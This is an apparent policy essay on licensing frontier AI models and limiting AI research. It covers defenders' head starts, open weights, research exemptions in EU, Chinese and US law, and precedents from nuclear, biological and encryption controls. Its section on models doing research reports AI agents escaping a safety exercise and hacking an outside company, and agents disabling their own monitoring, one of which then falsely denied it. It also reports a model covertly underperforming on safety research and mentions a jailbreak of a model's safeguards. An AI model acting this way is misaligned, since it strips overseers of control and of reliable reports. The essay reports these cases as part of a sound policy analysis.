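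Leicht and Phillips-Robins attach more value to short delays, at least for software, and Mozilla's experience with its Firefox browser supports them. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The model explains only part of the increase, because Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says the team had also become much better at directing such models and filtering their reports.

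Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that defenders across all the organisations in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws before a comparable open-weight model appeared. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in presenting open ones as dangerous, but their judgement of GLM-5.3 broadly matches CAISI's. On a test that involves attacking part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, so defenders had a head start of a little over four months on this skill.

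A repair can also help attackers before users install it. Firefox's developers publish changes to its code before the update reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security repairs that had been published but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. So defenders who use a head start to publish repairs also have to get them to users quickly.

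Some users are slow to install security updates, which is partly why Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after releasing one. Many owners of cloud servers were also slow to install the PHP repairs. A four-month head start is enough for a browser maker or a large hosting company to repair many flaws, but probably not for a small hospital to fix flaws in equipment whose supplier has gone out of business.

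The head start also helps only defenders who can use the model. If a licensing authority withheld a model from everyone during a six-month review, defenders would know the threat was coming but couldn't use the model to prepare. Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East describes a similar problem abroad. In spring 2026, Germany's central bank publicly asked for European access to Mythos, and a minister in Singapore told parliament that the government had no direct access to it. A delay is more useful if the authority lets defenders use the model before everyone else.

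Biological threats are much harder to prepare for, because defenders can finish less in four months. A DNA supplier could add new sequences to its screening list, and a government could order protective equipment, but most other defences take far longer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading American models on both biology and hacking tasks, and that the model refused none of the risky tasks.

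Leicht and Phillips-Robins conclude that governments must start building biological defences before a dangerous model exists. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to relying on delay is strongest in this case, since foreign developers could catch up long before a government finished those defences. But a delay of a few months could still help if most of the work were already done, for example if a vaccine factory had been built and only the choice of vaccine remained.

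### Weights published in another country

A national licence can bind domestic developers and foreign companies that sell access in the country. It can also forbid local data centres to host an unlicensed model and forbid hospitals and banks to use one. Leicht and Phillips-Robins can easily imagine the US government banning certain open models from American servers. Such a ban would stop most legitimate businesses from using the model, including those that wanted it for defence, but an attacker could still download the weights or run them abroad.

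The licence also can't prevent a developer in another country from publishing weights. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release very capable models with open weights. Z.ai voluntarily limited GLM-5.3 at first to selected security partners in controlled environments, but by late September anyone could download the model. Some officials already seem to expect this kind of spread. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets their message as an admission that nobody can now reserve powerful hacking tools for well-meaning users.

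A national restriction can also help foreign rivals. After a US order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June, South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) described an opportunity for Chinese companies. Yadav cites figures showing that Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had already risen from under 2 per cent in October 2024 to more than 45 per cent in April 2026.

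An American licence could still be useful, because American companies with closed models have usually been the first to reach a new level of hacking ability. The licence could decide when the public gets such a model and which defenders get it earlier. But the defenders' head start couldn't last much longer than foreign developers take to catch up. If they needed four months and the government held a model back for ten, attackers could spend the last six months using a foreign model about as good as the one still withheld from the public. The foreign developers might need somewhat longer if they had been relying on imitation.

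Chip controls could lengthen the head start by making it harder for foreign developers to train large models, but Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with a small share of the world's computing power. A similar rule in China would do more, since many of the strongest open-weight models come from there. But the two governments could not keep a capability scarce by themselves for long. If its training cost fell from $100 million to $1 million, developers in dozens of other countries could afford it, and each of those countries would need the same rule.

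## Whether research can be left free

Developers abroad catch up with the leading companies partly by reading published research, which covers many of the methods behind frontier models. Anyone can use a published method that makes training cheaper. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous ability scarce might therefore try to restrict research as well as finished models. Most of the laws and bills so far exempt research, at least in part, but people use the word "research" for three different activities.

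AI research can include three activities, which carry different risks. Publishing ideas, in a paper, a talk or a short program that demonstrates a method, does no harm until someone spends the money to apply them. Training a model turns ideas into weights, which are more dangerous because thieves can steal them as soon as they exist. A finished model used internally, by a developer's employees or by AI agents working for them, can already act on any computer the developer connects it to.

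### LeCun and the turbojet

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that governments could regulate products that reach the public, as they do with drugs, aircraft and cars, but should never regulate research. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had just called for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In a conversation with Andrew Ng, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun called delaying research and development "a new wave of obscurantism". He thought regulating research would only reduce the knowledge people need to make technology safer. If a small trial of a product revealed real harm, he would stop the product and let the research continue.

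Part of LeCun's argument is about timing. He asked how anyone could design safe jet engines before inventing the aeroplane. The forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes another version, in which he compared worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI today with worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. A safety official in 1920 would have had no jet engines to inspect. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, and engineers made the engines reliable by building them, running them on test stands and studying the failures.

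The comparison is convincing for systems that nobody yet knows how to build, but weaker for existing models, which can be dangerous without being superhuman at everything. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes a speech to a United Nations event in which LeCun called the dangers of AI "very widely overstated" and said that language models can invent new things only in coding and mathematics. But those are the skills an attacker needs to find flaws in software or encryption. The risks of testing also differ, because a jet engine on a test stand endangers only the people near it, whereas a model under test may be connected to the internet.

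LeCun's argument clearly covers publishing, but it is less clear whether it covers training. He opposed the halt, which would have stopped companies from training larger models. In the same conversation, though, he described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as "product development" rather than research, partly because the company no longer revealed how its models worked. By that standard, much of the training at frontier companies today isn't research either, and a government could license it without breaking his rule.

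LeCun's rule doesn't settle what to do about internal use. A model used only inside the company hasn't reached the public, so it isn't yet the kind of product he would regulate, but an agent that maintains the company's computers isn't doing research either. His UN speech doesn't address internal use because it concerns access to finished models. He compared limiting that access to limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century, which is an argument for open weights.

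### Where the laws draw the line

Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains two exemptions for research. One covers systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company that trains a model for sale can rely only on the second exemption, which ends when the model goes on sale. A company that built a model only to help design better models might try to claim the first permanently.

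The Act's preamble makes it harder to tell whether internal use is covered. It exempts models used for purely internal processes if these aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. Models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but the next sentence excludes models used for research and prototyping before they go on the market. A developer that used a very powerful model internally for a year before selling it could argue that this was research, and the European Commission could disagree.

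China's 2023 measures on generative AI have a simpler limit. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, however capable the model is.

California's SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their models. A large developer's published safety framework must explain how the developer reviews risks before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and how it handles the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Officials therefore get some information about models that nobody outside the company can see.

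The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives makes a similar distinction. It defines "deploy" as making a model available "to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination" with other software. Lending the model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, and neither does a company's own use. But the developer would still have to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether to use a model internally. It would also have to handle certain incidents, including loss of control of a model and deception, outside a test designed to provoke it, that undermines the developer's monitoring of the model.

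Export controls treat research differently depending on whether it is public. China's draft export controls of October 2026 would restrict 23 AI technologies but exempt any already made public in papers or open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). American rules have had a similar exemption for "fundamental research" since the Cold War. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* explains that technology from such research needs no export licence if the researchers intend to publish and accept no secrecy restrictions. It also reports that concern about China is putting growing pressure on the exemption.

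The American export rules thus favour openness, whereas the EU's pre-market exemption favours developers that do not release their models. A company that trains a model in secret and uses it only internally could benefit from the European exemption but not the American one. The reverse could be true for a university that publishes its methods and weights.

### Nuclear secrets and the *Progressive* case

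Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before governments required it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe how Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold results that might help Nazi Germany. One unpublished report found that graphite would work very well in a reactor because carbon absorbs so few neutrons. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. The German programme had other problems, so nobody can say how much the secrecy mattered. Conditions for secrecy were also unusually good, with a small group of scientists, a single crucial measurement and a rival that made a mistake.

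After the war, Congress made secrecy the default. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works outside government and has used only public sources. Lawyers call this "born secret". Mark and Scher see the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, and point out that there have been no widely publicised reports of a non-state group with a nuclear weapon. They acknowledge that secrecy may have contributed indirectly. The scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium is probably a bigger reason than secrecy.

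The main test of the law came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. The government sued, and in March a federal judge blocked the article, fearing that a mistake in the magazine's favour "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". That September a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine published the article in November, and no higher court ruled on whether the government can keep privately discovered ideas secret.

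The injunction delayed the article by about eight months and made it famous. Even a reader who understood it perfectly needed a fission bomb to set off the hydrogen fuel. Someone reading a paper on a cheaper way to train a dangerous model would face fewer obstacles, so the case for secrecy is stronger in AI. But AI methods are harder to keep secret, because thousands of researchers work on similar problems and many change employers.

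### Asilomar and the rules on pathogens

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with a set of precautions. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The scientists agreed to put off the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded, then relaxed them over several years as the risks came to look smaller than feared.

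Asilomar changed how biologists did experiments and left them free to publish. Ng, who otherwise agreed with LeCun in their 2023 conversation, thought Asilomar's precautions had been right because even the most powerful government can't shut off a pathogen once it has escaped. He rejected the comparison with AI because he saw no realistic risk of AI escaping and because a government can order a company to shut down its servers. The second reason holds only if the weights are still on the company's servers and someone notices the problem in time.

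American controls on dangerous pathogens became much stricter after someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001. Besides registering and being inspected, laboratories must get government background checks on everyone who handles the listed organisms. Many scientists expected the new rules to drive researchers away. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* by analysing published research on anthrax and Ebola.

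They found that more scientists published more papers on the two organisms after 2002, and that research did not become concentrated in a few institutions. But the research funding spent per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold. Authors also left the field faster than they did in research on a comparison bacterium that the rules didn't cover.

The rules probably did not cause all of this cost increase. The government was spending far more on defence against biological weapons, some of the money went on new laboratories and equipment, and papers often appear years after the grant that paid for them. Even so, the study is a reason to be wary of promises that a rule won't affect research, because a field can publish more every year and still get much less for its money. If the cost of handling a model safely doubled, an AI company might hardly notice, but a university department would have to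 give up half its experiments.

Governments have occasionally tried to control what biologists publish. After the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, an American advisory board recommended in 2011 that he leave out important details of the method. The board changed its mind the following year, but the Dutch government then required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent the revised paper to the journal *Science*. The government granted the licence, and *Science* published the work in full after a delay of several months.

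### How encryption controls collapsed

Until 1996 the American government classed strong encryption software as a munition, and anyone who wanted to export it needed a licence. Companies could usually export products only if the keys were short. A 40-bit key has

2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12

possible values, few enough for a determined outsider to try. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke one in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. The 128-bit keys that American customers could use had about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values.

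The controls were hard to enforce because people could write encryption software anywhere and copy it for free. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. The rules restricted software but not printed books, so in 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which readers abroad could scan to rebuild the program.

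The same rules affected research. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. As Mark and Scher recount, he told the court that the rules prevented him from teaching his own algorithm or discussing it at conferences. A district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. A panel of the appeals court agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision so that more judges could hear the case. In January 2000 the government relaxed the controls and let people publish encryption source code online if they notified officials.

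In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers discovered that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the short, weak keys designed for export in the 1990s. This is the least encouraging precedent for anyone who wants to restrict AI software, because the controls failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners and left a weakness that endangered Americans too. But encryption mainly protects people, so spreading it did much more good than spreading a tool for breaking it would have done.

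### AI research on breaking encryption

By 2026 models were finding new ways to attack cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November the company published papers about lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. According to its announcement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the main method was faster than existing ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

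The company treated more dangerous discoveries differently. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they had found the weaknesses. They said the findings were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new official standards for withstanding quantum computers. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had urged a faster move to such standards.

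The dispute was about whether the research should continue; few people objected to keeping the methods secret for a time. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, and the agency did not immediately reply when AFP asked about it (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported that the Trump administration had asked for a pause, and wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

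The joint statement doesn't mention the request or announce a pause. In it, the companies defend testing models' cryptographic abilities before release, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They also promise stronger safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. AFP took the statement as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing.

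The day before the statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser published an objection to slowing research, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially when defenders need time to respond, but she distinguishes this from "slowing down scientific discovery itself". People trust a cipher because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

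Her argument is strong against the hope that a pause would keep a weakness hidden, but weaker against the fear of theft, because nobody can steal a method that the laboratory hasn't worked out. How useful a pause would be depends on how close rivals are to the same discovery and on what defenders already know. A pause before the companies found these weaknesses would have left defenders without a warning. Once the NSA had told everyone to change systems, defenders could do most of that work without seeing a finished attack, though further research could still show which systems to replace first and whether the replacements are sound. A government could ask researchers to run the most dangerous experiments under tighter security, as the biologists did at Asilomar, without stopping the rest.

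The reported request also concerned models that no customer had used. A law that applies only on release would have given officials no power over those models. VandeHei reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more closely than the public knows, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and that in some ways this is "like a secret regulatory regime". He doesn't name the models or explain why officials stopped them. If the account is right, American companies are already less free before release than the published rules suggest, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply the same standard to each company.

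### Models that do research

Exemptions for research assume that people study the model, but AI companies now also use models to do research. In *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, although about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude chose experiments for a separate coding agent to run and drew conclusions from the results. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task.

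Models remain poor at some important parts of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) describes a test in which two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2 per cent. So people still do much of the work. But a company that uses its newest model to improve the next one is doing research and operating a powerful system at the same time, and a general exemption for research would cover both.

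Such a system can do damage without a public release. In July 2026 OpenAI's models "inadvertently hacked" the company Hugging Face, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put it, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner. The agents had escaped from a safety exercise, so the harm would have happened even if OpenAI had never sold the models. The incident also counts against Ng's view that AI would not escape, although he had in mind a far more capable system that could outwit everyone trying to stop it.

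OpenAI has described other incidents that involved its own staff or monitoring. In October it reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. These cases are evidence of weaker control inside the company, not of damage to outsiders.

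In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks and changed only how it described their purpose. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when told the work was for safety research, and about 16 per cent when told it was to make models more capable. This was a controlled test, so it doesn't show how much real research the problem spoiled. But developers use models to help write and run safety tests, and a licensing authority would have to rely on some of the results.

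Anthropic has tried a voluntary restriction on its own research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable. Suppose a new model makes this research twice as fast as the old one does. In 14 days with the old model, researchers would do work that would take seven days with the new one, so each wait would delay the company's research by a week. If the company finished a new model every three months, the delays would total about four weeks a year.

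Two weeks is long enough to run many tests and check that monitoring works, but too short for an outside authority to do a thorough review. The company can also abandon the experiment at any time, and competitors don't have to wait. Amodei announced at the same time that the company would wait at least six weeks before training its next model. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this longer delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

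The US government has already restricted a developer's internal use of its own AI once, with a rule designed for another purpose. Its export order of June 2026 covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026). Foreign engineers would have had to stop using the model, but the order would not have limited what their American colleagues did with it. A rule written for internal use could instead require secure storage of the weights, limits on what agents can access, and records of what they do. Such a rule would be much less restrictive than the proposed bans on AI that improves AI. A compute threshold could exempt most university laboratories, because few of them can afford to train or run a frontier model.

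### Free speech and the power to license

In the United States, the First Amendment limits how far any of these rules can go. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before anyone can hear it. Mark and Scher, who support both licensing the release of models and classifying research papers as secret, examined the two policies under this doctrine. They think licensing would probably survive a legal challenge, but classification would face a much harder one.

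Mark and Scher distinguish training algorithms from model weights by whether people use them to communicate ideas. People write training algorithms, discuss them and teach them in universities, so the First Amendment probably protects them, as the district court decided for Snuffle. Weights are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine, and nobody uses them to explain an idea. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose design is partly expressive, though the government can still regulate its lift shafts and fire exits. They admit that critics could call the comparison misleading, because a language model's function, unlike a lift shaft's, is to produce expression.

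A company or its customers could also argue that restricting a model restricts what people say with it. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model, in part because the First Amendment protects listeners. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by post. Even if courts do protect this text, Mark and Scher think a licence could survive as an administrative prior restraint, which courts allow if the procedure has enough safeguards.

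The Supreme Court set out such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*, another case from 1965, about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court said the board must decide quickly, go to court if it wanted to ban a film, and prove that the film was unprotected. An AI licence normally puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to prove that its model is safe. If a court decided that releasing weights was speech, that burden would be one of the easiest parts of the law to attack. A short deadline and a quick appeal would help the government's case but leave less time for testing.

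Classifying a paper would be a more direct restraint. Courts presume that orders blocking publication are unconstitutional, and Mark and Scher explain that the government would have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. In 1971 the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A paper on a cheaper way to train models would be very unlikely to meet the test, since any harm would depend on what other people later did with the method. Complete instructions for breaking a cipher that banks still use would come closer to meeting it.

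The government can set conditions more freely on research it funds, and companies can agree to keep their own findings secret, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December. But Mark and Scher conclude that licensing would need a new law, because courts now expect Congress to give an agency clear authority before it takes on a question of such importance. None of this legal analysis is certain. The *Bernstein* case left no binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether weights are speech. A duty to monitor an agent that rewrites a company's training program overnight would probably raise fewer free-speech problems than either policy, because the company could still publish whatever it liked.

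## What licensing costs and who gains power from it

A licensing law could be constitutional and still do more harm than good. Developers would pay for tests, the public would wait longer for useful models, some companies would never enter the market, and officials would gain power over the companies that did. Nobody has yet measured these effects for AI, but economists have measured several of them for drugs and medical devices.

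### New drugs after 1962

The best-known estimate concerns a 1962 US law that required companies to prove that new drugs worked. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to work out how much of this fall the law had caused.

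Peltzman used figures for 1948 to 1962 to build an equation that predicted the number of new drugs from how many prescriptions pharmacies had recently sold, how much patients spent on doctors, and how many drugs had already been introduced. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 a year to the law.

Peltzman found little sign that useless drugs had been common before the 1962 law, which suggests that the fall in new drugs did not come mainly from keeping useless ones out. Doctors kept prescribing drugs introduced before 1962 even after years of experience with them. The committees that chose drugs for public patients in Illinois and California were no more likely to choose a drug introduced after the law than one introduced before it. Peltzman estimated that patients lost benefits worth $300 million to $400 million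 a year, plus $50 million from weaker price competition. Even on pessimistic assumptions, the law saved them no more than about $150 million on useless drugs, and he cut that figure by more than half because buyers soon gave up drugs that didn't work. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on Americans' drug spending.

In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected that Peltzman had blamed the law for everything his equation could not explain. Thalidomide had also made doctors and companies more cautious, safety tests had become more elaborate, and chemists might already have found the easier drugs. These changes affected Britain too, where companies did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold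 in Britain. Grabowski and colleagues used the British decline to allow for the other causes, and estimated that regulation had multiplied the cost of each new American drug by 1.8 to 2.3. This accounted for more than a third of the total increase in cost.

Useless drugs may also have been more common than Peltzman thought. By the early 1970s, a review of medicines approved between 1938 and 1962 had forced about 600 off the market as ineffective. Peltzman studied only drugs with new ingredients, and acknowledged that experts were much more critical of products that combined existing ingredients.

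Peltzman's figures don't transfer directly to AI, because the 1962 law required proof that a product was useful, and the main proposals for frontier models do not. His calculation also leaves out bystanders, the people a frontier model licence would mostly protect. But licensing AI could discourage useful products in the same way. The public doesn't see the products that companies never develop, so it blames officials for approving a dangerous product but rarely for discouraging a useful one.

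Much of the cost of licensing depends on how quickly regulators grant approval. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later paper on the same question, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

### Medical devices and aircraft

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studies what happens when approval becomes easier. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of the riskiest devices generally need full approval based on clinical evidence, which costs $75 million on average. For the middle class, they usually have to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which costs $24 million on average and delays the product by ten months. For the lowest class, they generally only register their facilities. The cost figures come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies, which may have exaggerated them.

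Between 1980 and 2015 the FDA moved many types of device into a less strict class. Rogers compared these devices with similar ones that had not moved. When types such as soft contact lenses went from the strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and submissions to the FDA rose by 140 to 315 per cent relative to the comparison groups. The number of companies submitting a device for the first time rose by 600 per cent. Small companies with little experience of regulation increased their innovation most. Moving simpler devices from the middle class to the lowest raised new entry by 72 per cent, and the prices of outpatient procedures that used them fell by 32 per cent.

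Serious accidents and injuries did not rise significantly when medical devices left the strictest class, and they fell when devices moved to the lowest class. Rogers attributes the fall partly to the threat of lawsuits. Manufacturers of devices in the lowest class can no longer defend themselves in court by saying they complied with FDA requirements, so they have more reason to make their products safe. Safety improved mainly at large companies, which can't escape a big court judgment through bankruptcy as easily as small ones.

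This is strong evidence that approval keeps small companies out, but it comes from established products such as ventilator tubing, whose failures engineers understand. Rogers finds that relaxing the rules while people are still discovering how a device can fail may increase the danger, and frontier models are at that stage. Lawsuits also do little to deter harm that no company could pay for. The study therefore supports lighter rules for AI once developers and officials understand its failures well. It is also a reason not to give licensed developers immunity from lawsuits.

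Aviation provides no experiment as good as this, because every American airliner has to pass certification. Pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation also account for much of the industry's excellent safety record. Stricter certification of the airliner would not have prevented the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington, which killed 67 people.

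Home-built aircraft allow a rough comparison because they don't have to meet the FAA's design standards for factory-built ones. In 2011 they made up nearly 10 per cent of American private aircraft but had about 21 per cent of the fatal accidents. Some of the difference probably comes from how people fly them and from the risks of a first flight. The FAA had decades of crashes to learn from, each of which killed at most a few hundred people. An AI regulator would have to write its first standards with far less experience, so those standards would probably include more requirements that cost money without preventing any harm.

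### A voluntary framework and an export order

In 2026 the US government began to control the release of some AI models, although it had no licensing law. That spring the White House asked Anthropic not to give Mythos Preview to more organisations. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, officials seemed to fear that the wrong people would gain access to its hacking ability, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. Anthropic could in theory have refused, because officials had no specific authority to block a model. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

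On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covered. Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom they would choose with officials. The order barred reading these provisions as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

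Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and that the order doesn't define these partners or limit how long they can keep their privileged access. Many reports instead described the period as a review before public release.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a limited group. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that, according to several sources, the government had told the company this would be the order's first test. On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the letter barring foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone within hours.

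According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the likely legal basis is the Commerce Department's power under export rules to send a company an "is informed" letter. The letter imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to limit access to an AI model. Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible but incomplete, because export law has not traditionally covered a foreigner's use of software that stays on an American server. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to such use.

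The two sides gave different accounts of the hours before the letter. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the government had warned Anthropic about a way round Fable's safeguards and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had asked it to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes without giving details. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds another possible reason for the order. The government published neither the letter nor its evidence, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement.

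On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners it had identified to the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concluded from this that the government was adopting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

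Anthropic announced on 1 July that the government had lifted the export controls. In the statement, published by MLex (2026), the company said that Fable 5 would return gradually and that the government had cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations. Anthropic still had to coordinate with officials before giving Mythos to its foreign partners. A week later the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6, according to an Axios report quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In November it was still refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026).

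### The administration's defence

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He said the decision resulted from the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). When a congresswoman asked whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted it, he replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. No other department had formally reviewed the letter, and Kessler said the law didn't require such a review.

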